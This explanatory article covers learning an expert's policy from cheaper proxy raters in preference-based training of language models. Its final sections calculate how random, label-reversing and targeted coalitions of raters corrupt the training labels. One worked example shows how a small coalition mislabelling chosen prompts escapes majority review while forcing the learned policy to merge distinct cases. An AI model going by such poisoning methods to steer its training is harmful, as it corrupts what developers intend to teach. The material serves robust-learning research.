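# Adversarial and careless proxy raters in learning an expert's policy from preferences

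## What does it mean to learn an expert's policy from proxy raters?

Preference learning trains an AI model on comparisons. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and records which is better. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the kind of response the person preferred. Developers of large language models use this method to teach qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as helpfulness or sound medical judgement. In medicine, law and education, expert time is scarce, so most comparisons have to come from proxy raters, cheaper and more plentiful judges whose preferences stand in for the expert's.

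*When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* (Zhu, de Souza and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with two doctors. Two university students in their twenties each complain of a morning headache. An experienced doctor orders a blood test because a headache after lying down can have a serious cause, such as a tumour. A student doctor blames stress and prescribes painkillers. The two doctors also give different advice to a third patient, a 40-year-old teacher with fever, nausea and back pain. The learner has a few judgements from the experienced doctor and many from student doctors, and it must learn to advise patients as the experienced doctor would.

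The student doctor's judgements are still useful here. Both doctors treat the two headache patients as the same case and the teacher as a different one, so the student sorts patients correctly and is wrong only about what to prescribe. The argument for using proxy raters depends on this kind of partial agreement.

### Policies, rewards and preference labels

A policy assigns to every prompt x a probability distribution over possible responses y. A language model is a policy. The experienced doctor's preferences define the expert policy, π†, which is the target of learning. The student doctors' preferences define the proxy policy, π̃.

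The learner sees neither policy directly. It sees preference labels, each a record that a rater judged one of two responses to a prompt better. The usual theory supposes that behind the labels lies a reward function r(x,y), which scores each response, and that raters compare scores with some noise. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard version of this assumption, a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

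σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The difference inside the brackets is the reward gap. With a gap of 0, the expert is equally likely to choose either response. The expert chooses the better response about 88% of the time with a gap of 2, and more than 99% of the time with a gap of 5. An expert who scores the blood test 2 points above painkillers will therefore still choose painkillers in about 12 comparisons out of 100, so a single contrary label is weak evidence of a bad rater.

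Training then looks for a policy that earns high reward without straying far from a reference policy πref, usually the model as it stood before preference training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution departs from another, and a constant β sets the price of departing. The policy that maximises expected reward minus β times this divergence is

π(y|x) ∝ πref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β).

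Suppose the reference policy chooses only between the blood test and the painkillers, with equal probability. With a reward gap of 2 and β = 1, the optimal policy favours the blood test by e², or about 7.4 to 1, which is again 88%. With β = 0.5, the odds rise to about 55 to 1. A small β turns a moderate preference into a near-certain choice, whether or not the reward is right.

The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a separate reward model to the labels and then trains the policy to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) needs no separate reward model. It solves the formula above for the reward, so that a difference in reward equals β times a difference in log(π/πref). Training substitutes this expression into the Bradley–Terry model and adjusts the policy directly to predict the recorded labels as well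 as possible.

### Why more proxy labels are not enough

With unlimited labels from student doctors, covering every prompt and response, the learner could work out the students' reward gaps exactly. But the optimal policy for those gaps is the proxy policy, which, as Zhu and colleagues point out, is the best the learner can do without any expert data. More labels reduce the random error in estimating the proxy policy, but they don't bring the estimate closer to the expert's policy. For example, people tend to prefer longer answers even when these are less informative, and models trained on such ratings become long-winded.

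Pooling the two sets of labels treats them all as noisy readings of one reward function when they are readings of two, and the result mostly reproduces the larger set. Suppose the expert scores the blood test 2 points above painkillers, the students score it 2 points below, and the learner has 100 expert labels and 10,000 student labels comparing the two. About 88 of the expert labels and 1,190 of the student labels will favour the blood test, together 12.7% of all the labels. The reward gap that best fits this share is −1.93, almost exactly the students' opinion. Counting each expert label a hundred times brings the fitted gap to zero, which matches neither the expert's opinion nor the students'.

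The alternative is to learn from the proxies only what they share with the expert, and to use the expert labels to learn the rest. Zhu and colleagues prove that this can reduce the number of expert labels needed if four conditions hold, one of which is that the proxy groups prompts in the same way as the expert. They do not expect all four to hold when some proxy raters are adversarial.

### How proxy raters differ from the expert

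The student doctor is honest but less skilled. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a rater's competence with two numbers. The first, deliberateness, multiplies the reward gap before it enters the Bradley–Terry formula. With a true gap of 2, lowering deliberateness from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of a correct label from 88% to 73%, and lowering it to zero reduces the chance to 50%. The second number controls how close the rater's idea of the reward is to the true reward. A tired expert falls short on the first number and a confident student doctor on the second. Collecting more labels averages out the expert's slips but doesn't correct the student's misconception.

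A rater's skill can also vary by question. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, gave four simulated teachers different areas of expertise and used their comparisons to train an agent on a simulated walking task. The agent's average final reward was 259 when the algorithm picked teachers at random and 890 when it sent each comparison to the teacher most reliable on it. The experimenters gave the algorithm this reliability information, which a real system would have to infer.

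A careless rater is anyone whose labels carry little or no information, whatever the reason. *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Raykar and Yu, 2012) defines a spammer as an annotator whose label is statistically independent of the right answer. For yes-or-no labels, this means that sensitivity (the chance of answering yes when yes is right) and specificity (the chance of answering no when no is right) add up to exactly 1. Someone who tosses a coin fits this definition, and so does someone who always answers yes, with a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. Spammers who repeat one answer may be easier to detect in practice. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) studied two datasets with known spammers, one of harmful-language ratings and one a survey of crowd workers. Most of the spammers looked statistically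 like everyone else, and the minority who stood out tended to repeat one answer.

A consistently reversed rater, who keeps choosing the worse response, still provides highly informative labels. Raykar and Yu score annotators by (sensitivity + specificity − 1)². An annotator who is right 90% of the time on both kinds of item scores 0.64, and so does one who is right 10% of the time. Once the learner detects the reversal, it can flip the labels and use them. A malicious rater could produce this pattern, but so could one who misread the instructions.

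Flipping a rater's labels does not work if the rater is wrong only on chosen prompts. Suppose a rater labels 95% of prompts correctly and reverses the 5% that concern morning headaches. If the reversals fall evenly on yes and no answers, this rater scores 0.81, better than many honest people would. To catch the pattern, a statistical model must let each rater's error rate depend on the item. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a survey, covers several such models and calls it "fundamentally challenging" to establish that they can recover the true answers. This is difficult because the models allow many more possible error patterns.

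Colluding raters coordinate their answers. In the simulations of *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023), all the colluders on a task report the same randomly drawn label. Four colluders always agree, so their votes add up, whereas four raters who toss coins independently all agree in only one comparison in eight on average, so their votes largely cancel. Many methods for combining labels assume that raters err independently given the right answer, and collusion breaks that assumption. Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, describe a case from web search in which people coordinated links so that in 2006 a search for "miserable failure" led to the biography of George W. Bush.

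Strategic raters mislabel to move the policy towards their own preferences, not to damage it for its own sake. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) model them as labelling according to a false reward function, chosen so that the final policy moves towards what they really prefer. A student doctor who favours prescribing painkillers, and knows that colleagues disagree, might report a much stronger preference than he has. The paper proves that a single strategic rater can make one existing training method perform almost arbitrarily badly. In the proof, that rater exaggerates a preference about a feature of the responses that nobody, including the rater, cares about. The paper measures performance by the average satisfaction of all raters, not by agreement with one expert, so the worst case does not carry over directly to learning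 an expert's policy. Exaggeration would still shift any proxy policy that a learner fits to everyone's labels together.

Colluding and strategic raters are adversarial because they choose labels to damage or steer the learned policy. Raters who deliberately mislabel chosen prompts are adversarial too. But the labels don't show intent, so an honest doctor who is wrong about one topic can produce the same labels as a saboteur who targets that topic.

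### Corrupted labels and corrupted raters

The contamination fraction ε can mean the share of corrupted labels or the share of corrupted raters, and how much harm an adversary can do depends heavily on which one it means.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) adds an unknown disturbance to the reward gap of each comparison and assumes that the disturbance is zero for most comparisons. Any label may be bad, and the model doesn't link bad labels to particular raters. If honest raters would choose the blood test 88% of the time and an adversary flips 10% of all the labels, the observed share can fall to 78%. The pooled labels then look just like those of an honest population that favours the blood test less, and more data cannot distinguish the two cases. *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2019) gives the general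 result that when an adversary controls a share ε of the samples, no method can guarantee an error below ε, even with infinitely many samples.

Suppose the adversary instead controls 10% of the raters, and each rater labels 100 comparisons of this kind. An honest rater picks the blood test about 88 times, give or take 3, so a corrupt rater who never picks it is easy to spot. To pass as honest, a corrupt rater has to stay near the normal range, for instance by picking the blood test 82 times. If all the corrupt raters do this, the overall share of labels favouring the blood test drops by 0.6 percentage points, not 10. Rater identities matter because they let the learner judge each rater's labels together.

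Qiao and Valiant formalized this intuition by proving that if each source supplies a batch of k samples and a fraction ε of sources is malicious, the best achievable error is of order ε/√k, however many sources there are. For ε = 10% and k = 100, that is about one percentage point. With one sample per source, the error is again of order ε, as Chen, Li and Moitra (2019) note in *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches*. The first algorithms were too slow for most uses. Jain and Orlitsky found a fast one that tolerates any corrupted share of batches below one half. Their proven error bound has a constant factor of 100, so it guarantees little at realistic sizes, but in simulations the algorithm did nearly as well as an estimator that was given the list of bad batches.

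Preference data fits this theory imperfectly. Some raters label more than others. If one rater in twenty is corrupt and labels six times as much as each other rater, 5% of raters produce 24% of the labels. Honest raters also disagree with one another. Qiao and Valiant allow honest sources to differ from the target by up to η, and the minimum error then includes a 2η term that more labels per rater can't reduce.

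One person's labels can also be inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) used annotator identities to compare each person's scores on similar prompts. In one dataset, PRISM, the median annotator gave conflicting scores on more than half of such pairs. Some of this inconsistency may arise because a rater's state shifts during annotation and systematically distorts the labels, a possibility that *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers. If so, one person's early and late labels may need to be treated as if they came from two raters.

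## Under what conditions does proxy feedback help recover the expert's policy?

Zhu and colleagues state their four conditions for whole policies, not for individual raters. They compare the expert and proxy policies across all possible prompts: which prompts each policy treats alike, the full range of advice it gives, and how quickly that advice changes from one prompt to another.

An invented clinic illustrates the conditions. Its doctors can only order a blood test or prescribe painkillers, and its patients fall into three groups. The table gives each doctor's chance of ordering the blood test.

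| Patients | Student doctor | Experienced doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Morning headache | 10% | 90% |
| Sprained wrist | 20% | 10% |
| Unexplained weight loss | 90% | 90% |

The student agrees with the expert about weight loss, tests sprained wrists a little too often and is badly wrong about headaches.

### The four conditions

A level set of a policy is a group of prompts that all receive the same distribution of responses. The condition of shared level sets is that both policies sort the prompts into the same groups. For any two prompts x₁ and x₂,

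π†(·|x₁) = π†(·|x₂) if and only if π̃(·|x₁) = π̃(·|x₂).

The dot stands for all responses, so the condition compares whole distributions. The two doctors in the headache example meet it, although they prescribe different things. Zhu and colleagues consider the condition reasonable for student doctors, because basic medical training covers how to pick out the relevant details of a patient's account. They would not expect crowd workers with no medical background to meet it.

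The condition is strict even for student doctors. In that example, the expert worries more about morning headaches than about headaches at other times of day. A student who attributes all headaches to stress doesn't separate these patients as the expert does. To meet the condition, the student has to advise the two groups differently, even without knowing why the difference matters.

Image inclusion concerns the range of advice. Write X for the set of all prompts and π(X) for the set of response distributions that a policy produces across them. The condition is

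π†(X) ⊆ π̃(X).

The student must give every distribution of advice that the expert gives, though perhaps to the wrong patients. In the clinic, the student's column contains both of the expert's distributions (10% and 90%). A student who never ordered a blood test with more than 80% probability would not meet this condition. Zhu and colleagues again find the condition plausible for student doctors and less so for raters who lack the core concepts behind medical advice.

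Together, these two conditions allow less disagreement than the medical example suggests. If there are finitely many prompts, as when prompts have a maximum length, shared level sets give both policies the same number of distinct distributions, and image inclusion then makes the two sets of distributions identical. The expert and the student must therefore give the same pieces of advice, and can differ only in which group gets which piece. Real doctors will match this only approximately, a case the theorems do not cover.

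The condition of finite-dimensional encoding deals with the sheer size of the space of distributions. One number describes a distribution over two responses, and m − 1 numbers describe a distribution over m responses. A language model chooses among strings of tokens, the word fragments in which it writes. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible responses of up to ten tokens. Zhu and colleagues prove that with no limit on length the space of distributions has infinite dimension. Their condition is that the distributions the two policies produce occupy only a small part of this space, which D numbers can describe. Formally, a decoder φ turns each point of a region V in D-dimensional space into a response distribution, never turns two points into the same one, and covers everything that either policy produces:

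π†(X) ⊆ π̃(X) ⊆ φ(V).

The region V is bounded, with flat sides and D + 1 corners, so it is an interval when D = 1 and a triangle when D = 2. Distances in V must also agree with distances between distributions up to constant factors. For the distance between two distributions p and q, the paper uses

d(p,q) = β · max over y of |log(p(y)/q(y))|,

the largest difference in log-probability on any response, multiplied by the constant β from training. The hope that D is small rests on the narrowness of the task: few strings of tokens are valid sentences, and fewer still are medical advice. In the clinic D = 1, because there are only two treatments.

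The map π† ∘ π̃⁻¹ sends each distribution that the student gives to the distribution that the expert gives the same patients. The Lipschitz condition requires that this map never stretch distances by more than a constant factor L.

In the clinic, the student tests 10% of headaches and 20% of sprained wrists, a distance of 0.69 when β = 1. The expert tests 90% and 10%, a distance of 2.20. The ratio of the expert's distance to the student's is 3.2, the largest for any pair of groups, so L = 3.2. If the student tested 11% of sprained wrists instead of 20%, L would rise to 23, and if he tested 10%, no value of L would work.

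Zhu and colleagues illustrate this condition with two examples about drug doses. In the first, the student prescribes a dose close to the expert's. In the second, after a patient improves, the student changes the prescription by about as much as the expert would. The second fits the formula better because the condition compares changes between prompts. A student could be close to the expert on every patient and still violate the condition by giving identical doses to two patients to whom the expert gives slightly different doses.

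At the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Zhu and colleagues presented a looser version. Their slides replace shared level sets and the Lipschitz condition with one inequality, which must hold for all prompts x₁ and x₂:

d(π†(·|x₁), π†(·|x₂)) ≤ L · d(π̃(·|x₁), π̃(·|x₂)).

If the student gives two patients the same advice, the right-hand side is zero, so the expert must give them the same advice too. The old condition also required the converse, but now the student may give different advice to patients whom the expert treats alike. The clinic example needs this relaxation because the expert tests 90% of both headache and weight-loss patients, while the student treats the two groups very differently. The change makes the theory more realistic, since less skilled doctors may well react to irrelevant details, but it doesn't help when the student overlooks a relevant one.

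### Building the expert policy from the proxy policy

Lemma 2 of the preprint first shows that a map from the student's advice to the expert's advice exists. The map relies on π̃⁻¹, the inverse of the student's policy, which takes a piece of advice and returns the set of all patients who receive it. The map is well defined only if the expert gives all of those patients the same distribution, which shared level sets guarantee. If the student instead tested 10% of both headaches and sprained wrists, the input "10%" would have two correct outputs, 90% and 10%, and any function could at best compromise between them. The proof uses only the half of the condition that remains in the slides.

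Theorem 3 then breaks both policies into parts. In slightly simplified notation,

π̃(x) = φ(Θ·τ(x)) and π†(x) = φ(Θ·a(τ(x))).

The encoder τ turns a prompt into D + 1 weights that are non-negative and add up to 1. The linear layer Θ is a matrix whose columns are the corners of V, so it uses the weights to average the corners, which gives a point in V. The decoder φ turns that point into a distribution over responses. The expert policy uses the same three parts plus an adapter a, which replaces the encoder's weights with another set before the linear layer.

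In the clinic, V can be the interval from 0.1 to 0.9. The encoder gives a patient with a sprained wrist the weights (7/8, 1/8), and the linear layer computes 7/8 × 0.1 + 1/8 × 0.9 = 0.2. The decoder converts this to a 20% chance of a blood test. For the expert policy, the adapter first changes (7/8, 1/8) to (1, 0), which lowers the chance to 10%. It also changes the weights for headache patients from (1, 0) to (0, 1), which raises their chance from 10% to 90%. It does not change the weights for patients with weight loss.

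In the proof, Zhu and colleagues construct the adapter in the same order. They decode a point of V into the student's advice, find the patients who receive that advice, take the expert's advice for them, and encode it as a point of V. Lemma 2 ensures that the expert gives all these patients the same advice. Image inclusion ensures that a decoder fitted to the student's advice can also produce anything the expert might recommend. Under the Lipschitz condition, these steps together stretch distances by at most L times the two constants that relate distances in V to distances between distributions. They then express the result as weights. If several sets of weights lead to the same point of V, they choose the centre of the possibilities and show that this choice varies continuously.

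The proxy policy can be divided into an encoder, linear layer and decoder in more than one way. The theorem provides an adapter for any division that reproduces the policy, so the learner can use whichever one it finds.

### Training in two stages

In the first stage of training, the learner fits the encoder, linear layer and decoder to the proxy labels with the DPO objective. In the second, it freezes these parts, inserts the adapter and fits only the adapter to the expert labels, again with DPO. Zhu and colleagues accept that a method using both datasets at once might be more efficient. They separate the stages to compare the number of expert labels needed to fit an adapter with the number needed to learn the whole policy.

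In the clinic, stage one teaches the learner to recognise the three groups from the patients' own words. The expert labels are then needed only to estimate three numbers, one for each group. If the reference policy has no preference between the treatments and β = 1, a policy's chance of ordering the blood test equals the rater's chance of preferring it. A hundred expert comparisons for one group would then estimate a 90% preference with a standard error of 3 percentage points. Three hundred expert labels would be enough for all three groups, however many ways patients describe their complaints. Without the student labels, the learner would also have to work out from those 300 comparisons which descriptions belong to the same group.

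Freezing the shared parts also prevents expert labels from changing the encoder in stage two, so if stage one merged two groups, no number of expert labels will separate them.

### How many expert labels the adapter requires

Theorem 5 gives a sufficient number of expert labels for stage two. With that many labels, there is a high probability that the average loss on them is within ε of the true average loss for every adapter the learner might choose. A learner with low loss on its labels will then also have low loss on new comparisons.

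The guarantee is easy to prove for one fixed adapter, because the chance of a misleading sample falls exponentially with the number of labels. But it has to hold for every adapter the learner could choose, so the proof counts how many are distinguishable. It divides the space of weights into cells so small that an adapter's output hardly changes within a cell. Steeper adapters require smaller cells, with a width proportional to ε/K, where K measures how strongly the adapter, linear layer and decoder together can stretch distances. In D dimensions this takes about (K/ε)^D cells. In each cell the adapter's output is close to one of a finite list of values, so the number of distinguishable adapters is the length of the list raised to the number of cells. The number of labels needed grows with the logarithm of that count, so the number of cells enters as a factor rather than an exponent.

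Leaving out a constant and a smaller term for the desired level of confidence, the bound is

n = (D/ε²) · (96·K·√D/ε)^D · log(96·K₀·√D/ε),

where K₀ is K without the adapter's share. The bound on the adapter's steepness is proportional to L, so the middle term grows like (L/ε)^D. Doubling L multiplies it by 2^D. That means twice as many labels when D = 1, about a thousand times as many when D = 10 and about a million times as many when D = 20. A proxy whose advice blurs the expert's distinctions is therefore a modest nuisance on a simple task and ruinous on a complicated one. Demanding more accuracy is even more expensive, because halving ε also quadruples the factor 1/ε².

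Theorem 6 gives the corresponding number for a learner that has only expert labels. This learner starts from a general-purpose embedding, which represents each prompt as a list of D′ numbers. The bound has nearly the same form, with D′ in place of D:

n′ = (D′/ε²) · (48·K·E′·√D′/ε)^D′ · log(48·K·E′·√D′/ε),

where E′ is another constant, which the paper takes to be much larger than 1. Embeddings commonly have hundreds of dimensions or more, and the saving that Zhu and colleagues claim comes from replacing this large exponent with the small one.

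The formulas are useful only for showing how the number of required labels grows. With D = 1, ε = 0.1 and every other constant set to 1, Theorem 5 gives about 660,000 expert labels, far more than the 300 that would be enough for the clinic. With the same settings and an embedding of only ten dimensions, Theorem 6 gives more than 10³⁵.

### A proxy that is merely hesitant

The slides include a small artificial example in which each prompt is five numbers drawn from a normal distribution and there are three possible responses. The expert policy reduces the five numbers to one and computes the three probabilities from it, so D = 1. The proxy policy is a tempered copy that divides the expert's log-probabilities by T = 5 and rescales the resulting probabilities to add up to 1. If one response is 100 times as likely as another under the expert policy, it is only 2.5 times as likely under the proxy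 policy. If the reference policy favours no response, the same reward gaps produce log-probability gaps one fifth as large in the proxy policy as in the expert policy.

Such a proxy groups prompts exactly as the expert does. The expert's log-odds between responses vary five times as much from prompt to prompt as the proxy's, so L = 5 when measured in log-odds. Zhu and colleagues treat this case as meeting all their conditions.

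Image inclusion is hard to satisfy here. To match the expert's odds of 100 to 1, the proxy needs a prompt on which the expert's own odds are 100⁵ to 1, or ten billion to 1. Matching those odds requires a still more extreme prompt, and so on without end. Such prompts can exist in principle, because a normal distribution has no upper limit, but they make the log-odds unbounded. The encoding condition, with distances measured in log-probabilities, keeps the log-odds within a bounded region, and the sample-size theorems assume bounded rewards. A proxy that is uniformly more hesitant than the expert therefore cannot meet all these assumptions at once, unless the expert is indifferent everywhere.

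That failure matters little in practice. A learner who knows that the proxy is a hesitant copy of the expert can learn the proxy's reward gaps from proxy labels, and would then need only a modest set of expert labels to estimate the scaling factor, which is 5 here. This case shows that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary for proxy labels to help. Zhu and colleagues present them as a guide to data collection that describes the expertise proxy raters should share with the expert.

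### Does the comparison hold up?

Both theorems give sample sizes that are sufficient but may not be necessary. The preprint has no lower bound showing that every method restricted to expert labels needs more of them than the two-stage method does, so it does not prove that proxies reduce the number needed. Developers train useful models on far fewer than 10³⁵ comparisons, so the figure from Theorem 6 overstates how many direct learning needs. Part of the reason is that real preferences have structure a learner can exploit without any proxy, such as sparsity, where only a few of many features matter to the rater. In *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) found that methods built to exploit sparsity significantly reduced the number of labels needed, on synthetic data and on data for aligning language models.

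The comparison also uses the same constant K for both learners. For the two-stage learner, K includes the steepness of the adapter, which depends on how badly the proxy blurs the expert's distinctions. A learner that ignores the proxy has no adapter, and the difficulty of its task depends on how sharply the expert's advice changes from one embedded prompt to the next. Sharing K therefore makes learning without the proxy appear harder when the proxy is worse.

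More seriously, Theorem 5 assumes that stage one has recovered the encoder, linear layer and decoder exactly. Zhu and colleagues call this a reasonable approximation when there are many more proxy labels than expert labels, but they do not calculate how many proxy labels the approximation requires or how errors from stage one affect stage two. The constant K gives a rough idea of the effect of these errors, since an error in the encoder's output can grow by up to a factor of K in the final distribution.

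A large L also makes stage one harder. In the clinic, distinguishing a 10% testing rate from a 20% rate by two standard errors takes about 100 student labels per group, while distinguishing 10% from 11% takes about 7,500. If the learner can't distinguish the two rates, it may merge headaches with sprained wrists, and the later expert labels can't separate them.

Stage one also involves learning a policy from scratch, the problem that Theorem 6 addresses. If this really required as much data as the theorem states, no collection of student labels could ever complete stage one. If it requires far less, then learning directly from the expert also requires less than the theorem states. Proxies can still help, but the case for them is more modest. Suppose learning a medical policy from scratch takes a million comparisons. Student doctors might be able to supply that many, while experienced doctors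 could not, and under the four conditions the experienced doctors would spend time only on the adapter.

This has little experimental support so far. The December 2024 preprint contains no experiments, and according to its conclusion, an empirical evaluation was still in progress.

### The warning about crowdsourced and adversarial raters

Zhu and colleagues do not expect the Lipschitz condition to hold when some proxy raters may be adversarial, or when preferences are crowdsourced on a site such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay.

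They assert this without deriving it, and neither claim follows from the definition. Suppose there are finitely many prompts and the rewards are bounded. As long as the proxy policy never gives identical advice to patients whom the expert treats differently, the condition holds with a finite L, the largest ratio of the expert's distance to the proxy's over all pairs of prompts. Adversarial raters can therefore break the condition only by making the proxy policy treat two groups identically when the expert treats them differently. If they make it treat two such groups almost identically, the condition still holds, but L becomes too large for the guarantee to be useful.

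The conditions apply to the proxy policy, which the learner fits to all raters' labels together. The damage from adversarial raters therefore depends on how many of those labels they supply and which comparisons they target, so the presence of a few such raters doesn't establish whether proxy feedback will help recover the expert's policy.

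## How do careless and adversarial raters break those conditions?

In an invented example with only two responses, we can calculate exactly how each kind of bad rater changes the proxy policy. The responses are again a blood test and painkillers. For each prompt, the reward gap g is the expert's reward for the blood test minus the expert's reward for painkillers. Unlike the student doctors, the honest proxy raters here share the expert's rewards, so any difference between the proxy and expert policies comes from bad raters. All raters label equally often, so the share of bad raters equals the share of labels they supply. The reference policy gives each response a probability of one half, and β = 1.

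As in the clinic, a policy's chance of ordering the blood test then equals the share of labels that favour it. For the expert policy this is σ(g), the logistic function of the gap. For the proxy policy it is the share across honest and bad raters combined. Without bad raters the two policies are identical and L = 1. The calculations assume unlimited proxy labels except where they give a number.

### Raters who answer at random

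Suppose 20% of the raters toss a coin. The other 80% choose the blood test with probability σ(g), so the pooled preference is

0.8·σ(g) + 0.1.

Raters who always choose the response on the left have the same effect if the software shuffles the order.

The pooled preference rises whenever g rises, so two prompts receive the same proxy advice only if the expert also treats them alike. The condition that the proxy and expert share level sets therefore still holds. The condition on the range of advice fails because half of the coin-tossers' labels favour painkillers, even when the need for a blood test is obvious. These labels keep the pooled preference for the blood test below 90%, which corresponds to a reward gap of ln 9, or about 2.2.

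Image inclusion therefore fails for every prompt on which the expert is at least 90% sure. The hesitant proxy in the slides of Zhu and colleagues could match any level of confidence if some other prompt was extreme enough, but the proxy here is never more than 90% confident on any prompt. In two-stage training, stage one fits the decoder to the proxy's advice, and the adapter can then choose only among distributions that the decoder produces. On a prompt with a gap of 4, the expert would choose painkillers 1.8% of the time and the learned policy at least 10% of the time. A designer could extend the decoder's range if there were only two responses. But when responses are free text, the decoder has to learn from the proxy labels how to spread probability over possible answers, and those labels contain no examples of confidence above 90%.

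The Lipschitz condition holds as long as the expert's gaps are bounded, but L grows quickly with confidence. Take two prompts whose gaps are both very close to g, with g at least zero. Using the largest difference in log-probability as the distance, the ratio of the expert's distance to the proxy's is

1 + (1 + e^g)/8.

This gives 1.25 at g = 0, 2.05 at g = 2 and 7.95 at g = 4. (If distance means the difference in reward gaps, the last two figures are 1.9 and 7.2.) The ratio rises because labels from coin-tossers mask the honest minority opinion. At g = 4, painkillers receive 11.4% of the labels, with 10 percentage points from coin-tossers and 1.4 from honest raters. If the honest raters became twice as doubtful about the blood test, the total would barely change. When D = 10, raising L from 1 to 8 multiplies the sufficient number of expert labels by about a billion.

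*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) allowed for this kind of rater when training simulated robots and game-playing agents on people's comparisons of short video clips. It assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people make some errors however large the reward difference is. For a reward gap g, the model predicts a preference of 0.9·σ(g) + 0.05, so it can fit a very large gap even though the observed preference never exceeds 95%. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes a version that estimates the random share from the data. The expert presumably answers at random sometimes too, in which case the expert policy also has a ceiling, and image inclusion fails only if the proxies answer at random more often than the expert.

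A learner who knows what share of raters answer at random can also correct the pooled preferences directly. When that share is 20%, subtracting 0.1 and dividing by 0.8 recovers σ(g) exactly, and all the conditions hold again. *Adversarial Top-K Ranking* (Suh, Tan and Zhao, 2016) uses this type of correction to find the best items in a long list from pairwise comparisons. If a known share η of the raters is honest and the rest answer at random, the number of comparisons needed grows as 1/η², so 80% honest raters need 1.6 times as many comparisons as fully honest ones. That factor is about right for close decisions, but it is larger for confident ones. Measuring a gap near 4 with the same precision takes about nine times as many labels as it would without the random raters.

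### Raters who reverse every label

Now replace the coin-tossers with a share ε of raters who reverse the honest answer every time. They choose the blood test with probability 1 − σ(g), so the pooled preference becomes

(1 − ε)·σ(g) + ε·(1 − σ(g)) = ε + (1 − 2ε)·σ(g).

With ε = 10%, this is again 0.8·σ(g) + 0.1, so one reversed rater distorts the pooled labels as much as two coin-tossers do. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, simulates a teacher who flips each label by mistake with probability ε. A team of such teachers would produce the same pooled labels without any saboteurs.

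| Share of reversed raters | Pooled preference for the blood test at g = 2 | Possible range of pooled preferences | L needed for prompts near g = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88% | 0% to 100% | 1 |
| 10% | 80% | 10% to 90% | 2.0 |
| 25% | 69% | 25% to 75% | 5.2 |
| 40% | 58% | 40% to 60% | 18 |
| 49% | 51% | 49% to 51% | 207 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% only | no finite value |
| 90% | 20% | 10% to 90% | 2.0 |
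| 100% | 12% | 0% to 100% | 1 |

At ε = 50%, g drops out of the formula, and the proxy policy gives every patient an even chance of a blood test. Because it treats all prompts alike, shared level sets and the Lipschitz condition both fail, and the pooled labels contain no information about the expert.

When ε rises above 50%, the labels become informative again. Suh and colleagues point out that a mostly reversed population is equivalent to a mostly honest one with the two answers swapped, so they swap them back. At ε = 100%, the proxy policy orders the blood test with probability σ(−g). It groups prompts exactly as the expert does and preserves every distance between them, so L = 1, and the adapter only has to swap the two treatments.

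In the clinic from the previous section, the expert's mirror image would test 10% of patients with headaches or weight loss and 90% of those with sprained wrists. This saboteur would meet all four conditions, whereas the honest student doctor meets only the relaxed version. However, a mirror image can fail image inclusion if its preferences don't cover the expert's full range. For example, if an expert's preference for the blood test ranges from 40% to 90%, the mirror image's ranges from 10% to 60% and lacks the expert's stronger preferences for the test.

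Hostility alone therefore does not break the Lipschitz condition. A team made up entirely of consistent saboteurs is a better proxy than a team in which half the raters are honest, although real adversaries have no reason to be so consistent.

Undoing a partial reversal requires enough labels and knowledge of ε, which cannot be estimated from the pooled preference on a single prompt. Suh and colleagues prove that when ε is known, the number of comparisons needed to find the top items grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)², and that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Compared with ε = 0, this means 1.6 times as many comparisons at ε = 10%, 25 times as many at 40% and 2,500 times as many at 49%. Their simulations followed this curve almost exactly. When ε is unknown, the number of comparisons their guarantee requires grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)⁴, which means 625 times as many at 40%. They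 leave open whether a better method exists for that case.

### Raters who mislabel chosen prompts

Random and reversed raters affect every prompt by the same formula, so the shared level sets condition holds at any share of reversed raters except exactly one half. A coalition that chooses which prompts to target can break the condition with far fewer members.

Take two prompts, A with an expert gap of 2 and B with a gap of 3. The expert orders the blood test 88.1% of the time on A and 95.3% of the time on B. The coalition labels A honestly and always votes for painkillers on B. If it makes up a share s of the raters, the pooled preference on B is (1 − s)·σ(3). This equals the preference on A when

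s = 1 − σ(2)/σ(3) = 7.5%.

The proxy policy then orders the blood test 88.1% of the time on both prompts. The shared level sets condition fails, and no finite L satisfies the Lipschitz condition. Yet a large majority favours the correct response on each prompt, so a reviewer comparing the majority's choices with the expert's would find nothing wrong.

The same advice fits the labels on prompts A and B, so stage one's training doesn't require its encoder to separate them. If the encoder merges them, the adapter must respond to both in the same way. When the two prompts are equally common, the best it can do is order the blood test 91.7% of the time, the average of the expert's two preferences, no matter how many expert labels the learner has.

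The damage here is slight, since the learned policy is off by only 3.6 percentage points on each prompt and still favours the better treatment. It can be much greater when the honest raters have misconceptions, as the student doctors in the clinic do. The students order a blood test for 10% of headaches and 20% of sprained wrists, while the expert orders one for 90% and 10%. Suppose one rater in nine always votes for the blood test on headaches and otherwise labels as the students do. The pooled preference for the test on headaches rises from 10% to 20%, the same as for sprained wrists. The adapter must then give both groups the same advice, which is a 50% chance of a blood test if headaches and sprained wrists are equally common.

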